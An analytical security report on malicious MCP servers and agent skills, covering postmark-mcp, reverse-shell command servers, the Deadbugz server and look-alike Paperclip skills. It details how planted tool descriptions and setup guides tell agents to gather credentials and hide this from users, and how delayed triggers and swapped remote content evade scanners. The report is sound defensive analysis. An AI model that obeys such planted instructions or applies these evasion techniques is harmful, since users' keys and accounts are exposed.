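The publisher therefore seems to have released about ten versions on the first day and the rest by the third. The package was clean for about two days, and the malicious versions were then available for about eight. It was gone from npm by 25 September. Koi may have meant its sentence about months as a general warning, but neither that sentence nor Postmark's phrase about an attacker who "built trust over 15 versions" describes what happened here.

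The kind of attack users experienced depended on when they installed the package. Someone who installed it on the first day and let it update experienced a rug pull. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes this case, in which users who ran the latest version began to leak email without knowing it. But anyone who first installed the package after 17 September got a malicious version straight away. Because the package was malicious for most of the short time it existed, many users may never have had a clean copy.

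A rule to wait two weeks before installing any new release would have protected both groups, because the package disappeared before its first release was two weeks old. ReversingLabs flagged the package's recent publication and its lack of a declared source repository as concerns.

The short interval also makes some explanations of the publisher's motives less likely. Koi wondered whether an honest developer had run into money trouble or accepted an offer, but either is hard to fit into two days. A planned theft fits better, and perhaps so does a careless test, in which a developer who was releasing several versions a day copied messages to himself and left the address in. The address began with "phan", like the account name, and Koi thought the domain belonged to another of the developer's projects. The developer did not answer Koi's questions. The public malware databases treat the package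 as malicious, which is the right label for users whatever the motive, because it sent their email to a stranger.

### How many emails

Koi presented its estimate of the damage as a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which gives 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, between 3,000 and 15,000 messages a day would have gone to giftshop.club. Only the download count was measured, and it is not a count of users.

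Koi's weekly download count was also not a steady rate, because the package existed for only about ten days. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, which is consistent with Koi's count if nearly all of them fell within the week Koi measured.

Many of those downloads were probably automated. npm's *numeric precision matters*, from 2014, lists automated build servers, mirrors (outside copies of the registry) and robots that collect every package for analysis among the sources of the downloads it counts. A mirror usually fetches each new version once, on the day of release, and dozens of servers did so at the time. If the publisher used every number from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, there were nineteen releases, and the 1,643 downloads average about 86 per release. Forty automated downloads per release would account for 760 of the total, and eighty would account for 1,520.

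npm's deletion rules give another reason to doubt the estimate. Once a package is more than 72 hours old, npm lets its publisher delete it only if it had fewer than 300 downloads over the past week, no other public package depends on it and it has a single owner. Koi says the publisher deleted postmark-mcp himself after the company contacted him. If so, and if npm applied its rule, at least 1,344 of the 1,643 downloads came before the final week. They would then have fallen in roughly the first three days, when the publisher was issuing one version after another. Mirrors and scanners would produce this pattern, while a growing group of regular users would not.

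The inference fails if npm removed the package, which is possible because Koi had also reported it to npm. If the inference holds, replacing Koi's 1,500 weekly downloads with 300 and keeping its other assumptions reduces the estimate to 60 organisations and 600 to 3,000 emails a day. Those figures are still generous, since the 300 would also include automated downloads, and nobody has published data to support the 20% or the 10 to 50 emails per organisation.

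The number of victims is unknown and was probably well below 300 organisations. Koi, Snyk and Postmark do not name any. Larger figures still spread, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* changed the 1,500 downloads to 15,000 users. It kept Koi's figure of 300 organisations, although 20% of 15,000 would be 3,000. Even if there were few victims, the harm to each could be serious, because a single copied password-reset message can be enough to take over an account.

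### Remote access in a tool for running commands

Days after its first report, Koi described a second package, @lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server. Its tool lets an agent run commands on the user's computer and return the output. The publisher released the first version on 6 September 2025 and the malicious version, 1.0.6, on 30 September. That 24-day gap is much closer to the patient approach Koi had described in the postmark-mcp case.

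Version 1.0.6 still ran the agent's commands correctly, but it also opened two reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's machine to the attacker's server over which the attacker can send commands. A script in the package opened the first during installation, so even someone who installed the package only to inspect it was exposed. The server opened the second when it ran, and that connection lasted as long as the server kept running. Blocking installation scripts, a common precaution, would have prevented only the first connection.

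*NPM Malware Alert*, from Checkmarx, another security company, confirms both connections. Its researchers saw no sign that an outsider had hijacked an honest developer's account. They judged from the account's details and the order of events that the publisher had planned to attract users with a safe version and add the backdoor later.

The two companies disagree about the earlier versions. Koi calls the original completely legitimate, but Checkmarx recommends blocking every version. Version 1.0.5 had no backdoor, but it ran any command it received without checking who had sent it. The tool is meant to run commands, so the missing check matters most if something other than the user's own host can reach the server. Checkmarx's advice is still safer, because a user gains little by keeping an old release from a publisher who has attacked his users.

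| | postmark-mcp from 1.0.16 | mcp-runcommand-server from 1.0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Copies of emails sent with one tool | A command line with the user's privileges |
| When it starts | When the agent sends an email | At installation, and again when the server runs |
| New connection from the user's machine | None, because Postmark delivers the copy | Yes, to a fixed address |
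| Where defenders can find it | Email delivery logs, or a comparison of releases | Network logs, the installation script, or a comparison of releases |

Apart from its disguise, mcp-runcommand-server is conventional malware. The same backdoor would work in a package unrelated to AI, and security tools have long checked for installation scripts that contact unfamiliar addresses. The change in postmark-mcp is harder to recognise because adding a blind copy is a normal function of email software. The change needed no access beyond what the user had knowingly granted. A reviewer could tell that the line was malicious only by knowing that no user had asked for that recipient.

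The clean-up differs too. Victims of postmark-mcp have to replace any passwords or keys that appeared in the copied emails. Snyk also advised replacing the Postmark access token, although the code Snyk published sends that token only to Postmark. After a reverse shell, victims cannot identify exactly what was exposed, because the attacker could have read or changed anything the user's account could reach. Removing the package ends its own connections but does not undo what the attacker did through them.

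On 19 October, Korolevski (2025), a researcher at the software company JFrog, reported three successors on the Python registry in *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*. The packages, mcp-runcmd-server, mcp-runcommand-server and mcp-runcommand-server2, had 1,600 downloads between them. Before starting the MCP server, each one opened a reverse shell to the same internet address as the npm package.

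Unlike the npm package, these successors have no known clean period. Their Chinese-language documentation stated that the server automatically connects to "the specified IP:port" when it starts. Korolevski suggests that the attacker declared the connection openly to make it look innocent. A reader could assume from the wording that the user specifies the address, but the attacker had written his own into the code.

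### What removal from the registry achieved

Both npm packages disappeared from the registry soon after researchers found them. Checkmarx reported mcp-runcommand-server on 1 October, a day after the malicious release, and npm removed it promptly. The removals stopped new downloads from npm, which was especially useful for a package whose attack ran during installation.

Deleting postmark-mcp from npm did not remove it from users' machines, where it kept copying email until the user removed it and changed the host's configuration. Koi was right about this but overstated it by saying that all 1,500 weekly downloads were still compromised, because that figure included downloads by bots and downloads of clean versions.

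Deleting the package also left users without a clean update. npm never allows anyone to reuse a version number, even after a package is deleted, so nobody could replace version 1.0.16 with a harmless file. This rule usefully prevents publishers from changing the content of a version that users have pinned, but it also means that a fix has to be published as a newer release, and a deleted package has none.

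Other copies remained outside npm's control. npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* explains that several thousand mirrors receive a new public package within seconds. npm notifies them when it deletes something but cannot make them delete their copies. Many companies also keep a private store of packages. Checkmarx warned that such a store could keep supplying mcp-runcommand-server to employees after npm had removed it, and advised administrators to block the package there by name.

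Public records can help companies find remaining copies of postmark-mcp. By 26 September, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws and malware, listed the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. Security programs can check a company's installed software against such entries, but only the software they know about. Koi notes that MCP servers often don't appear in any inventory. When a host starts a server through a package runner, the server may be listed only in that host's configuration, so a scan of the company's software projects would miss it. Checkmarx published scripts that search the whole disk instead.

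Every stolen copy passed through Postmark's service, so Postmark, unlike npm, could have stopped the copying for all customers at once by refusing to deliver to the one address that received the copies. This would not have required touching customers' machines. Postmark's statement told users to remove the package and check their logs, but did not mention such a block. The reverse shells connected directly to the attacker, so they had no similar intermediary that could have blocked them.

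Postmark has since published its server on npm as @activecampaign/postmark-mcp, with three dependencies pinned to exact versions. The prefix @activecampaign is a scope, which npm reserves for one account or organisation, in this case Postmark's owner. An impostor would need access to that scope to publish under it. Users still have to know which scope to trust, since @lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server also had one.

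## Deadbugz: instructions withheld until three tool calls have been made

The malicious line in postmark-mcp reached users through a new release, so comparing two versions would have exposed it. In August 2026 the company Pillar Security reported an MCP server whose code had contained the malicious text all along. The server withheld that text from each client until the client had made three tool calls.

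The server went by the name productivity-suite and offered two tools, format_text and summarize. According to Fogel (2026), in *Deadbugz*, which takes its name from a marker in the attack's files, a connection ran as follows:

1. The client requested the tool list and received two ordinary definitions.
2. The agent called the tools, which formatted or summarised text as advertised. The server kept a separate count of calls for each client.
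3. After a client's third call, the server changed its replies to two kinds of request. One was tools/list. The other was prompts/get, with which a client fetches the text of a message template.
4. The new text directed the agent to look for login keys, Amazon cloud credentials, the history of typed commands and the configuration of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It also directed the agent to hide this from the user.

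After the third call, the model saw the new text only once the client requested the tool list again or fetched a prompt. The server's code declared support for change notices, which lead some clients to refresh the list. A client that ignored them would have kept the harmless definitions for longer. Changing the list because of earlier calls breaks the specification's rule on side effects, but a malicious publisher can ignore that rule.

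As in the WhatsApp demonstration, the agent would have done the damage with its own permissions, so confining the server would have achieved nothing.

### Twenty-three pull requests

The publisher tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. On 10 August 2026, the GitHub account zellkernel opened 23 of them in 74 minutes, all in unrelated AI and developer-tool projects. Seventeen added the remote server's address to an MCP configuration, four added an entry that would run a hidden Python script, and two submitted the server to directories or listings.

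The four script entries look incomplete. They pointed to a path in the user's home folder, which a pull request cannot write to, so something else would have had to put the script there first. Fogel does not describe such a step.

When Pillar reviewed the pull requests, 19 were closed, four were still open, and none had been merged through GitHub. A maintainer could have copied a change into a project by hand, so this doesn't prove that every project stayed clean, but nothing suggests that any was compromised.

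Pillar has good evidence for the trigger. Its researchers connected to the live server, sent only harmless text and received the altered instructions after three calls. This behaviour matched source code that the same account had published. The report does not show that any agent obeyed the instructions or that any credential left a machine, and it names no victim. The main route required a maintainer to merge the change and a developer to open the project in a host that connected to the server. The agent would then need to make three tool calls, receive the new instructions, follow them and have permission to read the files.

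The server's code had an option to report new connections, first calls and triggered clients to an address the operator supplied. The operator may therefore know how many clients reached the threshold, but Fogel does not give a count.

Pillar, which sells AI security products, calls this an active campaign. However, the publisher made little effort to hide. The source code was public, and the GitHub profile was linked to an account on X. This may also have been a prank or a clumsy experiment, but the risk to a user whose agent followed the instructions would have been the same.

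### Four kinds of trigger

Deadbugz used a call count, which is one of several conditions that can keep a payload dormant.

| Trigger | Example | Why a quick test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Call count | Deadbugz changed its replies after three calls from the same client | The tester stops too early |
| Elapsed time | A payload becomes active after a set date | The test takes place before that date |
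| Environment | A payload runs only on a machine that looks like a company's live system | The test machine looks like a test machine |
| Particular request | An instruction waits until the user types a phrase such as "thank you" | The tester never types the phrase |

Publishers can make a payload wait for several conditions at once. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious skills collected from two public registries. One of them, Stealth Ops, downloaded its second stage only if it had administrator rights, the machine's name suggested a live system and the time was outside working hours. The paper also describes attacks that store a payload in one session and run it in a later one.

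A tester can set off a call-count trigger by making enough calls. With a local server, the tester can also move the clock forward or give the test machine a more convincing name. Changing the tester's clock doesn't affect a remote server, which uses the publisher's clock. The publisher also sees the network address behind each request, and could treat a known scanning company differently from a customer.

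### What a test of a few calls can show

If a server changes its tool definitions after a client has made n calls, a tester will see the change only if they make at least n calls and then request the tool list again.

The table applies this rule to Deadbugz, to a server whose threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 5 to 15, and to a server that waits for 50 calls.

| Calls before the new listing (k) | Deadbugz (n = 3) | Random threshold, 5 to 15 | n = 50 |
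|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Missed | 0% chance of detection | Missed |
| 3 | Found | 0% | Missed |
| 5 | Found | 9% | Missed |
| 10 | Found | 55% | Missed |
| 15 | Found | 100% | Missed |

Each percentage is the share of possible thresholds that a given number of calls reaches. Ten calls reach six of the eleven (5 to 10), or 55%. A clean result after ten calls rules out a threshold of ten or less, but not a higher one.

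To see the instructions, a tester had to make three calls and then read the new listing. A tester who called format_text three times and read only the results would have seen correctly formatted text. Testers also can't pool their calls when a server counts each client separately. Ten testers who make two calls each make twenty calls in total, but none of them reaches three.

An attacker can raise the threshold from 3 to 300 by editing one number. Testing 1,000 servers up to that threshold would then take 300,000 calls. But a higher threshold also delays the attack. A user who makes five calls a day would take sixty days to reach 300, and many users would drop the server before then. The publisher of Deadbugz chose a threshold that most users would pass on the first day. Short tests are still worth running, because just twenty calls and a second listing would catch that sort of server.

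Liu and colleagues ran into these limits when testing skills. They selected 4,287 suspicious skills, ran each in an isolated environment with a 60-second limit, and invoked each three to five times with different inputs. Of these, 762 showed at least one warning sign, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. Reviewers also examined a sample of 413 from the 4,130 unconfirmed skills and judged 93.2% of the sample to be dormant malware whose conditions the short run had not met.

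Taken at face value, this means the test missed about 3,850 malicious skills, or roughly 24 for each one it confirmed. That count is hard to accept because the reviewers had no category for harmless skills that merely resembled malware. Their other two categories were legitimate security tools and attacks that work across sessions. Yet the same paper shows that pattern matching often flags ordinary code. Many of the 413 probably contained conditions that could not be met in a one-minute run, but nobody made those payloads run.

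Better-chosen inputs help expose triggers that depend on the request. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) reports that exploration guided by each tool's input format found data flows, not necessarily malicious, in real MCP servers that had already completed a shallow scan. A tester must also get the server running, which often fails. In *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a large study of how MCP servers use file access, 86.3% of local open-source servers written in Python started, but only 23.5% of those in Go and 11.9% of those in Rust.

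### Reading code that the publisher runs

A reviewer can find the withheld instructions in Deadbugz's source code without making three tool calls. The code contains the call counter, the threshold and the instructions, and all of these would be just as visible if the threshold were 300. A reviewer could also see a trigger based on a date, a machine name or a secret phrase, unless the publisher had disguised it.

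Most users will not be good at spotting malicious servers. In a small study in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), researchers warned participants that a platform held malicious MCP servers and asked them to find the four. Eight of the 20 participants found none, and only one correctly analysed the server that carried out a rug pull. Participants with security experience correctly analysed an average of 1.7 of the four, compared with 0.8 for the rest.

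Seventeen of the 23 Deadbugz pull requests pointed to a remote server run by the publisher, so even an expert could read only the code the publisher chose to show. The publisher could have put a harmless program in the public repository and run a different one on the server, or run the public program at first and replaced it later. Pillar could match the malicious behaviour it saw to the published source, but that does not establish that the live server contained nothing else. A user who sees a clean repository and clean responses from the connector has even weaker evidence, because a dormant malicious server would look the same as an honest one.

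Researchers face the same obstacle. *My Credentials, Please* had to leave out remote services and servers whose code was unavailable. Its static analysis, which examines code without running it, returned results for 4,292 servers, about a fifth of the 21,097 catalogued. The rest were not all remote, because the study also excluded or could not process some local servers.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested deployed servers directly because they may differ substantially from their registry entries. It fully tested 414 of 640 confirmed internet-facing servers. Testing from outside still has limits. For example, it can miss behaviour that depends on a trigger the testers had no reason to set off.

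*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from a public registry, but could examine only server descriptions, package identifiers and remote addresses, because the registry does not keep versions of tool definitions. A user therefore cannot look up there what a connector's tool definitions contained last month.

### Checking while the server is in use

A host that checks tool definitions during normal work does not have to guess the threshold. The user's own calls raise the count, and when it reaches the threshold, the server sends the altered definition and the host compares it with the approved one. This works whether the threshold is 3 calls or 300, and also when the trigger is a date or a particular request, provided that the trigger alters the definition.

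The host has to make the comparison on the user's own connection. An outside scanner that lists the server's tools every hour is a different client, and if it makes no tool calls, its count stays at zero. Regular outside scans are better at finding changes that a server makes for everyone. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked an MCP registry for 89 days, recommends tying approval to content and checking the registry repeatedly. It also found that rechecking servers according to their history of changes leaves gaps. A dormant server may have no such history until it becomes active.

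*MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that the MCP security tools it reviewed scan at a single point in time, so they can miss instructions that appear later. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for protecting tool definitions, notes that clients typically do not fetch and verify a tool's full definition again before each call. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), the protocol also requires no log of tool calls, so after an incident like Deadbugz a company may be unable to tell whether anyone made a third call. Fogel advises preserving the client's logs before any clean-up and looking for refreshed definitions and the agent's actions after the third call.

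#### Servers that switch behind an unchanged definition

Deadbugz altered text that the host could see, but a delayed switch need not do so. In *MCPShield*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against delayed switches. One of their weather servers kept its harmless tool definitions throughout, but began running malicious code at a random point between the fifth and the fifteenth call. The experiment used 16 patterns of delayed switch, all on local servers, with up to 15 calls per run.

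Their defence has three stages. Before use, it makes two test calls per tool with invented inputs, and a language model judges the results. During use, it runs the server in a restricted environment that blocks access to files and network addresses outside the server's permissions, and the model judges the activity that remains. Finally, it uses the first five calls as a baseline and, every three calls, compares later behaviour with that baseline.

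Without the defence, every attack in this group succeeded. The table shows the percentage of attacks stopped at each stage, rounded to whole numbers, and the percentage of harmless servers that the defence rejected in a separate test.

| Model | Before use | During use | Later comparison | Total stopped | Harmless servers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 35 | 1 | 91 | 2 |
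| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 54 | 27 | 95 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 58 | 18 | 79 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34 | 46 | 18 | 98 | 19 |
| MiniMax M2 | 22 | 44 | 18 | 84 | 12 |
| Qwen3 235B | 24 | 45 | 25 | 92 | 29 |

The test calls alone stopped between 2% and 55% of the attacks, depending on the model. All six models faced the same 16 patterns, so much of that spread probably reflects how readily each model flagged behaviour as suspicious, rather than whether the trigger had fired. The restricted environment stopped the most attacks for five of the six models, which it can do because it monitors what the server does, regardless of what is in the definition.

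The false alarms would be a nuisance, especially with Qwen3, which rejected more than a quarter of harmless servers. The estimates are also rough, because the researchers seem to have tested only about seventeen harmless servers, judging by the reported rates, most of which are multiples of one seventeenth.

Two design choices would weaken the defence against a determined publisher. Zhou and colleagues mark their test calls with a flag that the server can see, so a malicious server could behave well whenever the flag is present. An example server from another group of attacks in the same study did hold back its hidden file operations and network connections during test calls. The five-call baseline is also too late for Deadbugz, whose definitions could change after the third call, so the baseline would include the changed definitions. Comparing the definitions with the text the user approved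 would avoid this.

The restricted environment offers little protection with connectors, or against instructions aimed at the agent, as in Deadbugz.

#### Comparing responses with a trusted record

A user can observe a remote server's behaviour only through its responses. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records how a trusted tool responds to a set of test inputs. It later sends the tool a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the record, ignoring details that change every time, such as timestamps.

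The check was tested on tools that had been replaced with altered versions under the same description. For eight tools, the replacement responded differently to at least one recorded input. With 32 test inputs and a requirement that responses match exactly, the check accepted these replacements only 0.6% of the time. For two other tools, the replacement matched the original on every recorded input but still corrupted the agent's real calls. The check accepted both every time, however many of the recorded inputs it used. A payload that waits for a particular request would also pass if none of the recorded inputs triggered it.

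Across an agent's 16 tasks, the check reduced the number affected by corrupted tool output from 15 to nine. The agent's measured task success was the same with and without the check, so a company that monitored only completed tasks would not have noticed the corruption.

Chen and colleagues also ran the test inputs on 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of 59 tools began to respond differently from their recorded behaviour, although their version pins had not changed. The researchers do not present these changes as attacks, but the changes show that a tool's behaviour can change even when its version is pinned and its description stays the same.

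The method would probably have missed Deadbugz. Thirty-two test calls would have taken the client well past the threshold, but Fogel reports changes only in the tool definitions and prompts, not in the results of format_text and summarize. The method also suits some tools poorly; a tool that sends email, for example, would send a message for every test input.

### What a definition fingerprint would catch

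Fogel recommends that hosts fingerprint tool definitions at approval. Such a fingerprint would have detected half of what Deadbugz altered.

| What changes after approval | Does a fingerprint of the tool definition change? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The description in tools/list, as in Deadbugz | Yes, at the next listing | Reading the source, if the deployed code matches it |
| The text returned by prompts/get, as in Deadbugz | No | A separate comparison of prompt texts |
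| Instructions planted in a tool's results | No | Inspection of results before the model reads them |
| Different results behind the same definition | No | Comparison with recorded responses |
| Hidden theft with the same definition and results, as in postmark-mcp | No | Comparison of releases, or the logs of the service that carries the data |

A host that fingerprints the server's list of prompts could also miss the change to the prompt text, because the list gives each prompt's name and description, while the altered instructions arrived when the client fetched the prompt itself. The host would have to compare the fetched text, which is simple for a fixed template but harder for one that includes the user's input.

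*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, also uses "rug pull" for a backdoor added behind an unchanged tool interface and for a series of small changes that together make a tool malicious. The backdoor doesn't change the fingerprint, so a fingerprint check would miss it. Gradual changes to a definition would each set off an alert, but a user might approve them all because each one looks minor compared with the last version. Showing the user the original text as well as the previous version would make the accumulated change easier to notice.

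Hosts would have to pick out malicious changes from many ordinary ones. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a study of how MCP servers evolve, found that publishers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the earliest versions it examined and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest. A host could give more weight to the circumstances of a change. In Deadbugz, the definitions changed during use, without a new release. Some legitimate servers add tools partway through a session, but a legitimate publisher would have little reason to make a text formatter's description change after three calls.

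## The Paperclip skills: clean when listed, malicious six days later

The publisher of Deadbugz relied on pull requests, which a maintainer has to accept, and apparently none did. A month earlier, another attacker had used skills.sh, a public directory that lists skills without anyone's approval. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how copies of genuine skills climbed the directory's rankings in July 2026. The attacker made the copies' files malicious partway through the month, but the skills kept their names and install counts.

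Zenity, which sells security software for agents, presented the research at the Black Hat conference on 6 August, along with a free service that tests skills by running them (Zenity, 2026). Directory listings and a public malware record support parts of its account, but Zenity is the only source for the text of the malicious instructions.

### From 2 July to 2 August

Paperclip is a program for managing AI agents as if they were a company's staff. Its GitHub repository, paperclipai/paperclip, also contains skills with instructions for agents on how to use Paperclip. The attacker, using the account karli-paperclip, copied the whole repository into a new organisation, getpaperclipai.

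| Date (UTC) | What happened | Skill files |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registers the domain getpaperclipp.com and copies the Paperclip repository | Clean |
| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills | Clean |
| 6 July | The attacker adds a loader, code that downloads and runs another program, to the copied server software | Clean |
| 11 July | The attacker puts malicious setup instructions in seven places, and the skills stand eighth on the day's trending list | Malicious |
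| 13 July | The attacker publishes a malicious package on PyPI | Malicious |
| 20 July | The attacker publishes a second one | Malicious |
| 30 July | The attacker adds a loader that runs during installation of the copied software | Malicious |
| 1 August | Zenity notices the skills late in the day | Malicious |
| 2 August | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub remove the listings and repositories | Removed |

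skills.sh's *paperclip-create-agent* (2026), the listing for one of the copied skills, has "First Seen Jul 2", which is earlier than Zenity's start date of 5 July, the date of the first install counts it found. A skill appears on skills.sh once someone installs it, so the attacker may have made the first install on the day the copy went up. The clean period lasted six days counting from Zenity's date, or nine counting from the directory's.

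### One name, two sets of files

Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* calls skills.sh "a leaderboard, not a registry". On npm, the files behind a version number stay fixed, but a skill on skills.sh is stored in the publisher's GitHub repository, where the publisher can edit it at any time.

According to skills.sh's *API Reference*, a skill's permanent identifier consists of its source, here the repository's name, and the skill's name. The directory ties the install count to that identifier and keeps a hash of the skill's files in a separate field. The files changed on 11 July but the identifier stayed the same, so the malicious version's install count still included every install of the clean one.

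The change did not automatically reach people who already had the skills. The skills.sh installer puts files on the user's machine, and Releasebot's *skills Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the installer's release notes, describes updating as a command the user runs. Someone who installed the skills on 8 July and never updated them should still have had clean files in August, but someone who installed them on 12 July got the malicious files immediately, from a listing that already looked popular.

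Some of the listing's details made the skill look trustworthy without good reason. The label "Originally from paperclipai/paperclip" was true of the copied text, but users could easily read it as a sign of authenticity. Claude Code Marketplaces' *Create Agent Adapter*, a page in an independent directory, listed the look-alike under Paperclip AI's organisation and presented its 1,400 installs as proof that people were using it.

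Vercel had a check that should have caught the change. When someone installs a skill, Vercel's system compares the hash of the skill's folder with the one from the last review. If they differ, a Claude model reads every text file in the folder again. Vercel's warning signs include commands that decode and run encoded text, and the malicious instructions contained a command that did this with text from a remote server. Neither Vercel's description nor Zenity's report explains why the skills stayed in the rankings. The model may have classified the command as an ordinary setup step, or the system may never have passed it the relevant file.

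### The harmful step in the setup guide

An agent's context is limited, so skill authors usually put the essentials in a main file and the details in separate documents that the agent opens only when a task requires them. Zenity calls this progressive discovery. The main file of the look-alike's paperclip-create-agent skill used it in an unremarkable way. Paperclip had to be installed and running, and if its server did not respond, the agent was to read a setup guide first.

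From 11 July the guide contained a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server, followed by steps for installing the attacker's copy of Paperclip. The guide described this copy as the only supported version and warned against the genuine npm package. An agent that followed the whole guide ran malicious code immediately and left a trojanised copy of Paperclip on the machine.

The need to install Paperclip acted as a trigger, like the environment triggers in the previous section. If Paperclip was already running, the agent had no reason to open the guide. A tester who set up Paperclip before trying the skill would therefore have seen only normal behaviour, while a user who had never installed it was exposed.

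The skills for planning and for managing agents also led to the guide indirectly, by referring the agent to the main paperclip skill, which referred to its setup guide. skills.sh encourages users to read a skill's main file, SKILL.md, before installing it, but in these skills that file contained no harmful command, only a reference to another document. To find the command, users would have had to follow every reference.

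### A program that was never in the folder

The credential-stealing program was stored on the attacker's server, not in the setup guide. The guide contained an address on that server disguised as a health check, a page that monitoring software visits to see whether a service is running. The server returned about 13 kilobytes of encoded text, which decoded into a 10,035-byte program. The program checked 127 locations on Mac and Linux machines, and 108 on Windows, for login keys, cloud credentials and similar files. It sent what it found to the same server, and the command in the guide then deleted the program.

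The attacker could replace this program at any time without editing a file on GitHub or publishing a new version, or could serve researchers a harmless one. Zenity does not report that either happened, and the responses it captured all decoded to the same program, so the attacker may never have done either.

A hash of the listed files would not reveal such a swap, because it covers the address in the guide and not whatever the server returns. With the toy hash from the first section, a guide that reads RUN PAGE has the fingerprint 48. If the attacker changes the page from SHOW HELP to COPY KEYS, the page's fingerprint changes from 54 to 93, but the guide's stays at 48. A system that repeats its review only when the guide changes will not repeat it after this swap.

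The folder hash also missed other parts of the attack:

| Change | Does the hash of a skill's folder change? |
|---|---|
| Loader in the copied server software, 6 July | No, the code is elsewhere in the repository |
| Malicious setup guide, 11 July | Yes, for each skill whose folder contains the guide |
| Later edit to a guide in another skill's folder | No |
| Different program on the attacker's server | No |
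| Loader that runs during installation, 30 July | No, the script is elsewhere in the repository |

An honest publisher could put the program in the skill's folder, or record its hash beside the address so that a host could refuse to run a download that did not match. This works for a fixed program, but some skills need live information. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill called money-radar that fetched a list of about 60 financial products every time someone used it. Its instructions were to recommend the products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the agent's financial advice by editing the list on its own site, without touching the skill. A ban on downloaded programs would not have prevented this, because the agent was only reading data.

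In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated the same gap by changing the content behind a skill's link after the skill had passed review (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

### A loader that ran once per directory

The loader of 6 July was in the copied Paperclip server, so it affected people who had installed that copy. It ran when a user or agent asked the server to list, open or create a company, even if the request failed. The first time, it wrote a small marker file in the current working directory, using a name normally given to a compiler's file. It then downloaded the attacker's program, started it in the background and deleted it after a minute. On later requests from the same directory, the loader found the marker and did nothing.

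Unlike with Deadbugz, the malicious behaviour appeared on the first call. A tester who began recording after that call would have seen a server that behaved properly, however many requests they sent. To see the malicious behaviour again, they would have needed to use a fresh directory or know to delete the marker. The marker has some use as evidence because it remains after the downloaded program has gone. Zenity advises defenders to look for it together with other traces of the attack, because harmless projects contain files of the same name.

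Zenity does not say why the attacker chose the directory as the unit. A likely reason is that the program searched 56 locations inside the current project, so another project could contain passwords that the first did not.

The 30 July loader ran automatically when someone installed the copied software's dependencies, so even an agent that skipped the guide's download command but followed the remaining steps would still have started the theft. Disabling installation scripts would have blocked this loader, but not the download command or the loader in the server.

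### What 1.7 million installs means

By 2 August, the skills.sh counters for the look-alike's skills showed a total of more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity warns that this total adds up installs across skills rather than counting individual users, and that the number of victims is unknown. According to skills.sh's *Privacy*, the installer sends one event for each skill, with the skill's name, the agent's name and an approximate time. The site uses a fingerprint of the connection to remove duplicates within an hour, then discards the fingerprint. A person who installs six skills therefore adds six to the total, and installing them again on the same machine the next day adds six more.

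Automatic installations can inflate such a total quickly, so it is a poor measure of how many people were affected. If a company's build server set up a fresh environment every hour and installed six of the skills each time, it would add 6 × 24 × 28, or 4,032, installs from 5 July to 1 August. About 420 such servers would produce the whole 1.7 million, though nobody has shown that this happened.

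The individual counts also suggest that most installs did not come from people choosing one skill at a time. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs on the trending list and the six together had 46,600, so all six must have had almost the same number. In Claude Code Marketplaces' later listing, each of the six had between 58,400 and 58,600. Either people were installing the whole set with one command, or automated systems were installing it. If the six were always installed together, 1.7 million installs amount to about 280,000 installations of the set, including repeat installations.

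The look-alike also had far more recorded installs than the project it copied. skills.sh's *paperclipai/paperclip* page listed 1,600 installs for the genuine paperclip-create-agent skill in May. On 21 July, the copy had 130,600 installs and three GitHub stars. Vercel says people began inflating install counts within days of the directory's launch, and it looks for new skills from unknown repositories that reach the top ten with no sign of interest elsewhere. The look-alike seems to fit that description closely. The attacker had an obvious motive to inflate the count, but neither Vercel nor Zenity has published evidence that this happened.

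Most of the Paperclip skills' apparent popularity came after they had turned malicious. The install counters therefore do not really support the account in The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, that the attackers waited for downloads to pile up before they struck. Claude Code Marketplaces' *Paperclip Create Agent* showed 58,500 installs for that skill on 17 July, and Zenity saw individual counters near 300,000 at the beginning of August. More than half of the skill's installs therefore came after 21 July, at least ten days after the files had become malicious. The clean days got the skills onto the directory and perhaps past a first review.

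### Two hours on PyPI, three weeks on skills.sh

The attacker had much less success with Python packages. On 13 July the attacker published browser-use-headless, an imitation of Browser Use, a tool that agents use to operate a web browser. A matching skill, published under another look-alike organisation, contained instructions for agents to install the package. According to Zenity, the package was detected in less than two hours. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), is timestamped 19:50 UTC that day.

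On 20 July the attacker tried again with paperclip-ai, this time through PyPI's trusted publishing, and was detected in less than an hour. The malicious skills went online on 11 July and stayed up for about three weeks.

The two-hour figure measures only how quickly someone recognised the malware, which may not have stopped its distribution. Zenity recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July and does not say when PyPI removed them. Some of those downloads may have come from researchers and mirrors, as with postmark-mcp.

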